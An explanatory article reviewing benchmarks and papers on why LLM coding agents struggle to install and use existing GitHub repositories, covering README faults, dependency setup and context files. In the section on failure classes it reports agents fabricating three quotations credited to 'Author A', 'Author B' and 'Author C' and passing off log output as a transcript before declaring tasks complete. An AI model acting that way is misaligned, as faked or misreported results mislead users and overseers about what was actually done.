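# Why LLM coding agents struggle with full code repositories: context-window limits, tangled dependencies and README insufficiency

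## What does an agent have to do to use an existing repository?

A coding agent is a large language model that works on software in a loop. It issues a command or edits a file, reads the result, and chooses its next step. Developers use such agents to write new programs, repair old ones, and put other people's existing programs to use. Developers publish many of these existing programs on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *RepoMaster*, put the number of public repositories there at over 28 million and argued that the agents of the time made poor use of them.

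A repository holds a project's code, documentation, configuration and history. Its top-level directory usually contains a README, a text file for newcomers. *The Illusion of Agentic Complexity in README.md Generation* (2026) lists the usual contents of a README as the project's purpose, installation steps, usage examples and contributor guidelines.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that often cover a few characters of code. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account in one call. The window has to hold the user's request, whatever files the agent has opened, and the output of the commands it has run. Lyu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *GITAGENT*, write the loop in a form that makes the problem visible (slightly simplified here):

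$$A_i = \mathcal{M}(Q, A_1, O_1, \dots, A_{i-1}, O_{i-1}), \qquad O_i = \mathcal{E}(A_i)$$

Here $Q$ is the request, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $A_i$ is its $i$-th action, $\mathcal{E}$ is the machine the model works on, and $O_i$ is the output of that action. The list inside the brackets grows at every step, so a long job can fill the context window even when the repository is small.

A framework is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts, limits and memory. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a very simple one, ReAct, in which the agent only takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Claude Code and Codex are the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. Much of the research uses two open-source frameworks, OpenHands and SWE-agent.

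Finally, code depends on other code. *DI-BENCH* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) separates internal dependencies, which link parts of the same project (such as one file importing another), from external ones, which come from outside it. External dependencies include packages, system libraries, drivers, and the trained weights that a machine-learning program needs. Environment setup means installing all of these and configuring the machine so that the repository runs. Even a slightly wrong version can cause a failure. In one example from the paper, a model specified version 1.1.0 of the package scikit-learn where the project needed 1.2.2 or later, and the program did not run.

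### Restoring one photograph

Suppose a user wants to remove the scratches from an old photograph. Microsoft hosts a repository for this, *Bringing Old Photos Back to Life*. *GitTaskBench* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks built on existing repositories, includes it under the name DeScratch. The repository has 64 files, 394 functions and 82,321 tokens. Ni, Wang and colleagues estimate that a doctoral student in computer science needs about two hours to understand it and complete its tasks. The agent receives the path of the photograph, the path of the repository, a folder for the result, and an instruction to name the result "output".

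The agent first has to find the entry script, the file that starts everything else. The candidates are `run.py`, `GUI.py`, `predict.py`, and separate test scripts for the whole image and for faces. With a poor README, the agent would have to guess or read code. This README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces in full, is good. It gives the command for `run.py` and describes restoration as possible with "one simple command after installation and downloading the pretrained model".

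The user must first copy a folder called `sync_batchnorm` from a different repository into two separate places in this one, download a file that locates facial landmarks, download and unpack two sets of weights, and install a list of packages. LinuxLinks' *Machine Learning in Linux*, an independent walk-through, lists the two weight archives at 653 MB and 1.9 GB.

The README is also dated. It lists Python 3.6 or later as a requirement, but Microsoft's *Issues* page for the project includes a February 2024 report of an error under Python 3.10. Another report from the same month is about the graphical interface, which had begun to warn users that it would need a commercial licence. The repository had not changed since October 2023, but external dependencies can change even after work on the code that relies on them has stopped.

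The agent must then choose the arguments. It has to pass `--with_scratch` for a scratched photograph and `--GPU -1` on a machine without a graphics card. The repository puts its results in a subfolder called `final_output`, which isn't where the user asked for them, so the agent must also move and rename the file.

Wang and colleagues print the log of an agent doing this task, which took seven runs. The models in their experiments date from August 2024 to March 2025.

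The first run stopped at once because the agent had started the script from the wrong folder. The second ended with exit code 0, which indicates that a program finished normally, and a message that all the processing was done, but the output folder was empty. The earlier output included warnings that three we​ight files did not exist. The agent went back to the README, downloaded the weights and ran the script again, but got the same message and the output folder was still empty.

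On the fourth run, the agent asked for more detail and got the actual errors. `run.py` starts the stages of the restoration as separate commands, and one of them, `detection.py`, had crashed while the exit code stayed at 0. `detection.py` imports `networks` from the folder `detection_models`, and the import fails because `sync_batchnorm` is missing from that folder. The agent installed the missing dependencies, according to the log, but the same error came back. That makes sense given the README, because `sync_batchnorm` has to be a folder in the right place within the code, and installing packages does not put it there.

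On the fifth run, the scratch detector crashed again, but a photograph still appeared in `final_output`. An agent that checked only whether a file existed would have wrongly stopped there. This one copied the folder into place, found another missing package on the sixth run, and completed the pipeline on the seventh.

The log doesn't show whether the agent removed the scratches. The restoration step works from a mask, an image that marks where the damage is. During the last run, the agent's script created a blank mask before calling the detector, and the folder ended up with two masks and two output pictures. The agent compared the original with one of those pictures, noted their dimensions (559 by 878 pixels against 556 by 876) and format, and declared the job complete. The log doesn't establish which mask went with which picture, or that anybody looked at the scratches. The final listing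 also has no file named "output". Wang and colleagues present the log as a demonstration of robustness, and the agent did recover from repeated errors, but its final check was much weaker than the debugging before it.

People run into the same trouble. A reader of the LinuxLinks article reported that the program had sat for two hours without finishing. The pasted output contains "python: not found" twice, because the reader had launched the program with `python3`, but the program tried to launch its own stages with `python`, which that machine did not have.

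This whole repository would fit easily into the 128,000-token context windows of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, but not into the 32,000-token window of the GPT-4 version that Lyu and colleagues used in 2023. In this example, then, the material that accumulates during the work (logs, error traces, files opened twice) strains a 2024 model's window more than the code itself does. In larger repositories, the code alone can exceed the window.

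### Tasks that look similar

Results on coding agents often travel from one kind of task to another, and for three kinds this is risky.

In code completion, the model sees part of a file, perhaps with other files from the repository for context, and fills in what is missing. It doesn't have to install anything, and many completion tests don't run the resulting code. A model can therefore be excellent at code completion without ever having dealt with setup problems such as a missing weights file.

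Bug fixing is closer to using an existing repository, because the agent must understand unfamiliar code. The usual test has been SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes as 500 problems, each derived from a GitHub issue (a report that users or developers file about a project) in one of 12 Python repositories. But the testers prepare the environment for the agent and use the project's own tests to judge its patch. Zhang and colleagues report that only 1% of patches in the original SWE-bench concern build configuration. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also describes the test as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its material has entered models' training data. The scores therefore may not show how well an agent would handle a repository it has never seen, such as a photograph tool it is opening for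 the first time.

Writing a repository from scratch and using an existing one take overlapping abilities, but I would not assume that an agent that can do one can do the other. In 2025 most researchers treated writing one as the harder task, and Wang and colleagues argued for reuse partly because building whole repositories remained a major challenge. More recent results weaken that premise. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a product description, an interface specification and an empty folder, and counted a task as solved only if the result passed every hidden test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, solved 15 of 17 tasks. Most of the tasks derive from well-known projects that the models had probably seen in training, which inflates the score somewhat. More importantly, the testers had installed the required tools and dependencies beforehand, and an agent that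 designs its own code does not have to work out someone else's design.

CORE-Bench, in which an agent has to reproduce a scientific paper's results from the code published with it, is a better guide to what newer models can do with other people's code. The leaderboard page for *CORE-Bench Hard* lists code understanding and dependency management among the abilities the benchmark tests. The team that runs the leaderboard declared the benchmark solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, after Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model of late 2025, did far better in Claude Code than it had in the team's own framework. Some of the gain came from correcting grading errors. Reproducing a paper's results is also a narrower task than adapting a repository to a new request, since the code was written to produce those results. Even so, some agents can now do this kind of work, and any explanation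 of why agents fail at it has to account for that.

### Where the diagnosis came from

The idea of agents using GitHub as a store of tools predates RepoMaster. In December 2023, Lyu and colleagues built GitAgent, which searched for a suitable repository, set it up, applied it to the request and stored it for later use. They identified two difficulties: repositories have flaws, even those from large companies, and their documentation is often incomplete. When GitAgent got stuck, it searched the project's issues and pull requests (changes that other developers have proposed) for someone who had already solved the problem.

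GitAgent was tested on the same photograph repository. Across 12 requests, each run five times, it found the repository every time, set it up in 85% of attempts and completed the request in 63.3%. The official recipe for building the environment had bugs, which the agent fixed with the help of a pull request. More attempts failed while using the repository than while setting it up, though this evidence comes from one repository and a 2023 model.

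The team later revised the paper as *Enhancing Open-Domain Task-Solving Capability of LLMs via Autonomous Tool Integration from GitHub*, with versions dated June 2025, and renamed the system OpenAgent. The revised paper lists more difficulties: unreliable repositories and documentation, tools that do not quite fit the request, and long workflows with many chances for error.

Most of the later discussion starts from Wang and colleagues' version, also from 2025. They argue that a README alone gives an agent too little guidance, because READMEs can be "vague, incomplete, or even erroneous". An agent that goes further into the repository then meets "overwhelming information and tangled dependencies". They describe both as constrained by the models' limited context windows.

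These causal claims can be tested. If limited context windows are why agents struggle with large repositories, models with much larger windows should have far less trouble. If tangled dependencies are the obstacle, a map of the links between files should help, especially where the links are densest. If insufficient READMEs are the cause, agents should do well when the README is complete.

The photograph example doesn't fit that last prediction well. The repository's README covers the weights, the copied folder and the list of packages, which together account for nearly every failure in the log. The agent had these instructions but ran the program before following them. It lost most of its seven runs to installation and to a program that reported success when it had produced nothing. Wang and colleagues' list includes neither problem.

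## Where do agents fail when they are given a repository and a task?

The photograph log covers one agent on one task, so it doesn't show how common those problems are. Ni and colleagues ran several agents on every task in GitTaskBench, the benchmark that includes the photograph repository, and classified the failures. Each agent had to handle installation itself.

### The tasks and the scores

GitTaskBench contains 54 tasks on 18 repositories, all in Python. Image processing accounts for 16 tasks, office documents for nine, security and privacy for nine, speech for eight, web scraping for six, and video and physiological signals for three each. The tasks include colouring an old street photograph, separating two people talking on one recording, and turning an Excel workbook into structured data.

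Ni and colleagues chose the subject areas first, then searched for repositories, partly with the help of language models. Each repository had to use Python, have at least 50 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), have been active in the past five years, and offer ready-to-use weights and a simple setup. The selected repositories range from about 4,900 to 2.9 million tokens, with an average of about 449,000.

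Human experts completed every task by following each repository's own instructions, as an agent would have to. Where a file had restricted access or the instructions were on another website, they downloaded the file or wrote the instructions into the README. So when an agent fails, the repository isn't broken, or at least it worked on the experts' machines. Ni and colleagues estimate that a doctoral student would need between half an hour and three hours per repository, with an average of 1.34 hours.

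The benchmark has two main measures. The execution completion rate is the share of tasks in which the agent runs the repository and leaves an output that exists, isn't empty, and has a format that the test script can process. The task pass rate is the share in which the output also meets a quality threshold set for that task. For speech enhancement, which means cleaning the noise out of a recording, Ni and colleagues give the example of a PESQ score of at least 2.0 and a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 15 decibels. PESQ is an automatic estimate of how good the speech would sound to a listener, and 15 decibels means that the speech carries about 32 times the power of the remaining noise. (A diagram in the same paper puts the PESQ limit at 1.5.)

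Some tasks have much stricter pass thresholds than others. When an agent extracts measurements from a recording of skin conductance, every value in three columns has to match the reference. A video converted to comic style only has to score 0.7 for similarity to the original, where an identical copy scores 1. It also has to stay under a generous limit on a second measure of image difference. An agent could probably pass this test as worded by returning the video unchanged.

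The best system in the original paper was OpenHands running Claude 3.7, a model Anthropic released in February 2025. Averaged over two runs, it completed 39 of the 54 tasks (72.22%) and passed 26 (48.15%).

In the 13 tasks in between, the agent got the repository to work and delivered a usable file, but its content wasn't good enough. These were a third of the cases where the agent delivered a usable file. One published test result, for the photograph repository, appears to come from a task that asks for a map of the scratches. The agent delivered a valid map, but the area marked in both its map and the reference was only 12% of the area marked in either.

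The completion rate miscounts some runs. In one run on VideoPose3D, which estimates a person's posture from video, the agent had evidently run something, but it failed the completion test because its output had two coordinates for each joint and the script expected three. The test can also count a failed run as complete, as some of the failures below show.

Ni and colleagues added a third measure, alpha, to estimate whether using an agent is worth the money:

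$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(T_i \cdot MV_i \cdot Q_i - C_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $T_i$ is 1 if the agent ran the repository successfully and 0 if not, $MV_i$ is what a freelancer would charge, $Q_i$ is a human rating of the output from 0 to 1, and $C_i$ is the agent's token cost. A freelancer's fee for restoring a photograph was estimated at about $10. On the photograph repository, OpenHands lost about $4 per task with Claude 3.5 and made about $3 with the cheaper GPT-4.1. Alpha was not calculated for Claude 3.7, but its tokens cost an average of $29.80 per completed task at June 2025 prices. An agent can therefore pass the quality test and still be a poor substitute for a freelancer.

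### Five kinds of failure

Ni and colleagues sorted the failures into five classes, and environment setup accounts for 65.04% of the failures. In the simplest example, the agent was given the repository for pdfplumber, a library that extracts text from PDF files. It read the README, found the right commands, and wrote a sensible short script, but got an error because pdfplumber was not installed. The run ended there, though one installation command would probably have been enough to get a result.

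Other setup failures are harder to fix. One agent installed the image library OpenCV and the numerical library NumPy, but their compiled parts were incompatible under Python 3.12. It tried an older NumPy, reinstalled OpenCV, kept getting the same error, and gave up.

Workflow planning failures come next, at about 11%. The agent does things in the wrong order or stops too soon. For example, an agent with a task on NeuroKit, a toolkit for physiological signals, read the first 80 lines of the README, found both the installation command and a usage example, and then stopped.

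Errors in repository comprehension cause roughly a tenth of the failures. In one task, an agent had to transcribe a recording with the speech toolkit FunASR. It opened the right source file and read the class `FunasrApi`, which defines `rec_file` as a method, but its own script then imported `rec_file` as a free-standing function. Neither a thin README nor a failure to find the relevant code can explain this mistake.

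Runtime failures make up roughly another tenth. In one case, an agent wrote a workable script to hide a watermark in a picture, but the run timed out after 180 seconds, before the script produced the picture.

The remaining 5% are failures to follow instructions. Some are trivial, such as a wrong file name. Others look more like cheating. One agent had to collect quotations from a website using Scrapy, a web-scraping framework. When the connection timed out, it made up three quotations, credited them to "Author A", "Author B" and "Author C", ran its script and submitted the result. Another agent, again working with FunASR, sent the program's log messages to the file where the transcript should have been, saw that the file was not empty, and declared the task complete. Such a file is non-empty and in the right format, so it can raise the completion rate even though it contains none of the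 transcript.

### How solid is the 65%?

Real failures often have more than one cause. Ni and colleagues list typical signs of each class of failure but give no rule for classifying a run that shows signs of two, as some of their own examples do. An agent that had to remove the background from a picture tried twice to install PyTorch, a large machine-learning library. Both times the framework cancelled the command after 30 seconds, and the agent then submitted without having done anything, which they count as a planning failure. The agent that invented quotations did so only after a network timeout, which they list as a sign of an environment setup failure.

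The photograph log would be just as hard to classify. The agent had skipped an installation step, which caused the log's central error, a failed import inside the repository's own code. The scheme, however, treats that kind of error as a sign of poor comprehension.

If Ni and colleagues had classified failures by their earliest cause, both of their mixed examples would have moved to environment setup, and its share would have been even higher. But the classes record where attempts stopped, and an agent that never gets past installation has no chance to call the wrong function or misread the output. Perfect installation would therefore not turn 65% of failures into passes, because some of those attempts would have failed later for another reason.

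The classes also have no obvious place for outputs with the right format but poor content. Such outputs accounted for 13 of the 28 tasks that OpenHands with Claude 3.7 didn't pass. The error analysis doesn't include that system, but the four other models it covers, in two frameworks, also produced substandard outputs. The 65% is therefore better evidence about why agents fail to run a repository than about why users don't get what they asked for.

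Ni and colleagues report similar weaknesses across the agents, but the share of failures from environment setup ranged from 24% for one pairing of model and framework to 85% for another. Environment setup was the largest problem for most of these agents, but in the pairing with 24%, another class made up half of the failures.

The prompts may be part of the problem. The task prompt contains the sentence "The environment is ready to use" near an instruction to install whatever is missing. An agent that took the sentence literally might well behave like the one that never installed pdfplumber. SWE-agent's standard prompt, written for fixing GitHub issues, also includes an instruction not to install any packages. Ni and colleagues deleted that line because it conflicted with the task.

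### Spreadsheets and photographs

The agents did much better on text than on images or speech. Most handled office document tasks well, such as reading Excel files with Eparse or splitting PDFs with PyPDF. These tasks usually take a short script that imports the library and calls it. Image and speech tasks mostly require a trained neural network, so the agent has to install more packages, download weights and choose settings before it gets any output.

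The image tasks were harder than the office tasks even though their repositories are smaller, which suggests that the volume of code was not the main obstacle. Ni and colleagues count an average of about 62,000 tokens in the six image repositories and about 190,000 in the three for office documents. Five of the six image repositories would fit whole into a 128,000-token context window.

The human times follow the same pattern as the agents' results. The image repositories averaged about two hours each, and the office ones 40 minutes. Faker, a library that generates made-up names and addresses, took half an hour even though it is the largest repository in the benchmark at 2.9 million tokens, while StyleTransfer, with fewer than 9,000 tokens, took more than two hours. Getting a trained network to run seems to be the slow part for both people and agents.

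Familiarity may also contribute. Scrapy and PyPDF are widely used, so a model has probably seen many examples of both in training and could write the right call from memory without learning much from the repository. The benchmark can't separate this effect from that of the lighter installation, and it has too few office repositories to resolve the question.

### More time and more steps

If agents fail because installation is slow, giving them more time should help. Ni and colleagues tested this with OpenHands and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from August 2024. They varied the time allowed for each step in one series of runs and the number of steps in another.

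| Time per step | Step limit | Completion | Pass | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 s | default | 18.52% | 12.96% | $0.68 |
| 600 s | default | 21.30% | 14.82% | $1.94 |
| 1,200 s | default | 46.30% | 35.19% | $2.65 |
| 1,800 s | default | 50.00% | 35.19% | $6.52 |
| 600 s | 30 | 44.44% | 33.33% | $2.67 |
| 600 s | 70 | 50.00% | 33.33% | $3.96 |
| 600 s | 100 | 53.70% | 37.04% | $4.10 |

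Raising the time limit from 10 to 20 minutes per step more than doubled the pass rate. Ni and colleagues conclude that environment setup may take most of the time, which is plausible because large packages and model weights are slow to download. The machines had nine virtual processors and 33 GB of memory, and the description mentions no graphics card, so running a neural network would also have been slow. If so, much of GPT-4o's poor performance in the main results came from the 10-minute limit rather than any misunderstanding.

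But the table has an odd jump. With 600 seconds per step, the agent completed 21.30% of the tasks at the default number of steps and 44.44% with a limit of 30 steps. Unless the default was below 30, a tighter limit doubled the score, and the paper doesn't explain why. Some other difference between the two series may be responsible, and if so, it could also account for some of the apparent benefit of more time.

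The step limits are also doubtful because Ni and colleagues found that OpenHands did not strictly enforce them, and a run with a limit of 30 could leave more than 70 recorded events. Within that series, raising the limit from 30 steps to 100 increased the pass rate by less than four percentage points, or two tasks. Raising the time limit from 20 minutes to 30 increased completion slightly but did not increase passes, and it more than doubled the cost. More time does seem to help GPT-4o up to a point, but the experiment was too loosely controlled to show by how much.

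### An easy version of the problem

GitTaskBench leaves out much of what makes repositories hard to use. Its selection rules favour simple setup. Ni and colleagues went further in the prompt they used to search for repositories, where they asked for code that is as simple and user-friendly as possible and preferred projects that need no trained weights. They then filled gaps in the documentation. A user who finds a repository on GitHub gets no such help, so the benchmark probably understates how much trouble installation and poor READMEs cause in practice.

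The README in each repository had been enough for a human expert, once any missing instructions were added, and the task prompt told the agents to read it first. Most of the agents' failures still came during setup. Vague or incomplete READMEs therefore can't explain much of what went wrong here, though Wang and colleagues' complaint about them may be fair for GitHub as a whole.

The human success rate of 100% may not be directly comparable with the agents' rates. Agents in two of the frameworks, Aider and SWE-agent, used Python 3.12, which Ni and colleagues blame for the clash between OpenCV and NumPy. Several of the repositories predate that version. If the experts used an older Python, their task was easier than the agents' task.

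The sample is small, with 54 tasks, so each task is worth 1.85 percentage points. Even if the tasks were independent, a pass rate of 48% would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. They aren't independent, because 16 of the 18 repositories have three tasks each, and an agent that can't install a repository is likely to fail all three. Differences of a few points between systems therefore mean little. All the code is in Python, so the results don't measure how agents handle the installation tools of other languages. The age of the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, is by now a more serious limitation than any of these.

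### Later scores

Two newer frameworks have raised the score using models of the same generation. RepoMaster, which gives the model a map of the repository, reached about 63%, according to Wang and colleagues. *EnvX* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that makes a to-do list from the documentation and works through the installation before starting on the user's request. With Claude 3.7, it completed 74.07% of the tasks and passed 51.85%, which means it completed one more task than OpenHands and passed two more.

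EnvX's much larger gain with GPT-4o depends on the time limit set for OpenHands. EnvX passed 33.33% of the tasks, while OpenHands passed 14.82% with 600 seconds per step and 35.19% with 1,200 seconds. Chen and colleagues also checked the outputs themselves because the official test scripts did not work directly with their system, so the scores may not be strictly comparable.

Searches turned up no GitTaskBench scores for models released in 2026. Ni and colleagues promised a regularly updated public leaderboard, where newer scores may appear. The version of their paper in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, is dated March 2026 but reports the same 2025 results, so citing it can make the numbers look more recent than they are.

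Other benchmarks give some idea of how agents performed in 2026, although none of them repeats these tasks. Agents now do fairly well when they only have to set up a repository. On a test of 100 repositories, *SetupX* (2026) reports a pass rate of 92% for its own system, 19 points ahead of Claude Code. Research code is much harder. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026) found that the agents it tested could complete even a minimal CPU run in only 51.7% to 58.6% of the repositories where such a run was possible. Often the packages installed and most imports worked, but the repository's own scripts still failed. The five frontier models in *DeployBench* (2026), which also uses published research code, passed between 7.8% and 51.0% of its 51 tasks.

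## Why is following the README not enough?

Ni and colleagues filled the gaps in GitTaskBench's READMEs, so the benchmark can't provide evidence for Wang and colleagues' complaint about poor READMEs. Wang and colleagues also group together faults that require different responses from an agent.

### Four kinds of fault

Some READMEs leave out installation steps. *Adapting Installation Instructions in Rapidly Evolving Software Ecosystems* (Gao, Treude and Zahedi, 2023) describes a project that added an installation section containing only the words "coming soon". Most omissions are harder to spot. *BootstrapAgent* (2026) gives the required Python version as an example of what repositories leave out. An agent that guesses the wrong version often can't recover later, because the errors come from incompatible versions rather than from any one command. *ResearchEnvBench* found that the dependency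 lists in research repositories also specify compilers and extra frameworks poorly.

Other READMEs contain wrong instructions. One README in Gao and colleagues' sample had a command with the option `--system-site-packages`, which makes the machine's system-wide packages visible inside a project's private environment. A user reported the command as faulty, and the maintainers removed the option. An agent that trusts the README has no reason to suspect such a command until something breaks.

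README instructions can also become outdated. Another project moved from Python 2 to Python 3, but its maintainers didn't update the version in the README until three years later.

Finally, a README can be correct and still not cover the task. Gao and colleagues found that when maintainers add commands for running a program, they often give only the default settings or a template with blanks. One project's README was accurate but at first covered only some of its modules, so anyone who needed the others had no instructions until the maintainers added commands for them. Better maintenance can't fully fix this, because maintainers can't foresee every request. The photograph repository has a good README, but its maintainers couldn't have known that the agent would need to name the result "output".

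### What maintainers correct

Gao and colleagues randomly sampled 400 Python and Java repositories that were active between 2015 and early 2023, and read 1,168 changes to the installation instructions in their READMEs. Such changes are routine, since 378 of the 400 repositories had at least one and the average was 23 per repository. More than half of the changes they read concerned what users need before installing, mostly dependencies.

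The team then looked for the reason behind each change in commit messages, issues and pull requests, and found one for 614 of them. The main reasons were these:

| Reason for the change | Number |
|---|---|
| New version of the software | 131 |
| Formatting or other presentation problem | 93 |
| New or altered functionality | 83 |
| Unfinished content | 78 |
| Changed command or file path | 76 |
| Changed dependency | 52 |
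| Maintainers' own wish to improve the text | 50 |
| Wrong instruction or content | 48 |
| Request from a user | 13 |
| Outdated content | 12 |

Unfinished content was a more common reason for README changes than wrong instructions. I think the 12 cases of outdated content badly understate how often READMEs are out of date. Another 342 README changes followed a change in the code, and any README that lagged behind the code was out of date until it was updated. Gao and colleagues don't report how long those gaps lasted.

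The counts also cover only faults that somebody noticed and fixed. The sample included only repositories with at least 500 commits (recorded changes) and some history of work on their installation instructions, which excluded most abandoned projects. So the study shows that installation instructions need constant repair, but we can't infer from it what share of the READMEs on GitHub are wrong today.

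Besides the README, an agent can often use a project's configuration files for continuous integration, the automatic process that installs and tests the software whenever a developer changes it. Developers are more likely to notice when these files are out of date, because the tests stop running if the installation commands fail. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) compares the two sources using an installation agent called SetupAgent. With all the files available, the agent built working environments for 44 repositories, compared with 33 when it had only the continuous-integration files and 15 when it had only text files, which include READMEs. When it had all the files but couldn't improve its commands over repeated attempts, it built only 11. At least for this agent, being able to try again after an error mattered more than reading the right file.

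### Errors planted in working READMEs

EnConda-Bench is the most direct test of what agents do with a faulty README. Kuang, Li and colleagues published it in October 2025 in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*. They took 323 repositories with working READMEs, planted errors in the READMEs, and asked agents to find the errors and build the environment anyway.

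Professional annotators first set up the repositories by hand and discarded any with faulty instructions. Two models, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then rewrote each README several times, adding two errors per version and changing as little else as possible. The model also recorded each error's type, a description and the correct fix.

A weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote an installation script that followed each faulty README exactly. If the script still worked, Kuang and colleagues discarded the error as harmless. After a further check by GPT-4.1 mini and by people, 1,230 faulty READMEs remained. The team split and combined the errors in these READMEs to produce 4,201 READMEs with 9,471 errors. Most of the resulting READMEs have one or two errors, and a few have ten or more.

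The errors come in six types:

- Dependency errors, such as a missing package or one with the wrong name.
- Command errors. One README tells the user to run `bob build` in a project that uses a different build tool, GNU Make.
- Wrong paths or missing files, such as a misnamed image folder.
- Steps in the wrong order, such as installing packages before creating the environment they belong in.
- Version errors. One README lists Python 3.6 as supported when the project needs 3.8 or later.
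- Everything else, including unclear explanations and messy formatting. Only 312 errors belong here.

Kuang and colleagues scored the agents at four points. The agent had to name the type of each error, describe it, propose a fix, and produce a script that built the environment and ran the tests successfully. GPT-4.1 mini judged the descriptions and fixes against the recorded answers. For error types, the score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the agent's reported errors that are real) with recall $R$ (the share of real errors that it reports):

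$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

These are the results for Claude 4 on its own, in OpenHands, and in Repo2Run, a framework built for installing repositories:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Description | Fix | Working environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 alone | 37.1 | 80.6 | 50.8 | 45.1% | 28.5% | 3.1% |
| OpenHands | 48.0 | 87.5 | 60.1 | 54.2% | 36.1% | 10.6% |
| Repo2Run | 49.5 | 77.5 | 60.6 | 52.2% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

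Repo2Run, which scored an F1 of 60.6, reported the right type for more than three quarters of the planted errors, but about half of its reports were wrong. An agent that raises so many false alarms may change lines that were already correct.

The description score shows whether the agent knew what was actually wrong. Kuang and colleagues found cases in which a model chose the right type without locating the faulty command, which is possible when there are only six types to choose from. Repo2Run described 52.2% of the errors correctly. (F1 isn't a share of errors, so the step from 60.6 to 52.2 is not a loss of 8.4 points in any strict sense.)

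Repo2Run scores only about five points lower on fixing errors than on describing them, so it could usually propose a repair when it understood an error. OpenHands scores 18 points lower, although it runs the same model and described slightly more errors correctly. Identifying what is wrong with an instruction and correcting it seem to be separate problems, and correcting it depends partly on the tools the agent has for trying things out.

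Much of the last drop, from 47.3% to 22.9%, could be arithmetic, though Kuang and colleagues mainly read it as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis. They score fixes one error at a time, but the environment works only if the agent has dealt with every error in the README, and the READMEs average 2.25 errors. An agent that fixes each error 47.3% of the time would clear a README with two errors in $0.473^2$, or 22.4%, of cases, which is close to Repo2Run's 22.9%. The same calculation gives 13.0% for OpenHands, which achieved 10.6%.

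The calculation is crude because it treats the errors as independent and assigns two to every README. Agents should succeed more often than this on READMEs with a single error, so some failures may come from agents that find the right fix and then don't use it. Kuang and colleagues saw this in individual runs, where a model suggested the correct command but left it out of the final script. This probably matters most for the model working alone, which reached 3.1% rather than the roughly 8% expected from the same calculation.

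### The missing comparison

None of this shows how many of the failures the planted errors caused, because Kuang and colleagues report no scores for the same agents on the original READMEs. The errors would have lowered the score of Repo2Run with Claude 4 by 67 percentage points if it could build 90% of the environments from correct instructions, but by only seven if it could build 30%. The annotators' work shows that people could follow the original READMEs, but agents may still have failed with them, since the agents in GitTaskBench often failed at installation with READMEs that people could follow.

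The checks on the errors don't show that the installation would finish either. Kuang and colleagues required only that it get past the affected step once the error was repaired.

Claude 4 built 3.1%, 10.6% or 22.9% of the environments depending on the framework it ran in. The READMEs were the same each time, so the quality of the documentation can't explain the differences.

The planted errors may also differ from natural ones. The models that wrote them were told to change or add a sentence or two, which favours false statements over omissions, whereas Gao and colleagues found unfinished content more often than wrong instructions. Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote errors and were tested, so they may have recognised their own kind of mistake more easily. The prompt also told every agent to look for errors and listed the six types, which an ordinary request does not do.

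Kuang and colleagues tried to show that their EnConda-Bench tasks are realistic by having people rate their difficulty from 1 to 5, alongside tasks from four benchmarks built on real repositories. The averages were close, at 3.95 for EnConda-Bench and between 3.78 and 4.08 for the others. But the EnConda-Bench average can't be right as printed, because the raters put 30 of the 100 sampled tasks at 1 or 2, 47 at 3 and 23 at 4 or 5, which allows an average of 3.16 at most.

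All four models in the study date from the first half of 2025. *EvoConfig* (2026), a later installation system, ran on all 4,201 READMEs but again used GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The low success rates come from older models, and newer ones may do much better with a faulty README.

### Instructions written for agents

Ordinary READMEs may be a poor guide for agents, but many developers already write a file better suited to them, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It contains an overview of the code, commands for building and testing it, and the project's conventions. Most popular frameworks support these files, and more than 60,000 public repositories include one.

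In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran the first large controlled test of files like AGENTS.md. They gave four agents, using models from the second half of 2025, 300 bug reports from popular repositories and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written such a file. Each agent attempted each task once without a file and once with a model-generated file. On the 138 tasks, each agent also worked with the developers' own file.

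Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the popular repositories and by 2 points on the others, and raised costs by 20% and 23% respectively. Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points. None of these changes in success rate is statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

The agents did use the files. They ran the package tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the higher cost. But the overviews didn't help them find the relevant files any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the generated files mostly repeated existing documentation, so they deleted the READMEs and other documents and tried again. Generated files then improved results by 2.7% on average. A summary seems to help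 a little when a repository has no other documentation and otherwise to waste tokens.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result with newer models. Claude Code passed 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. Khatri found that in the runs that came closest to passing, the agents had made design or coding mistakes, which no fact about the repository would have prevented. However, the experiment had only 17 tasks, and Khatri estimates that it had a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

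One result from Khatri's study suggests that these files are useful for giving an agent facts it can't easily guess and can use at once. The AGENTS.md of a compiler called opshin includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per task without the file and 2.44 times with it, though the comparison covers only a handful of tasks.

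Both studies concern fixing bugs and adding features, and Gloaguen and colleagues installed each repository before the agent started. So neither study tests installation, where the README matters most. A developer's file with the right Python version and a working sequence of commands might help an agent a great deal with that step.

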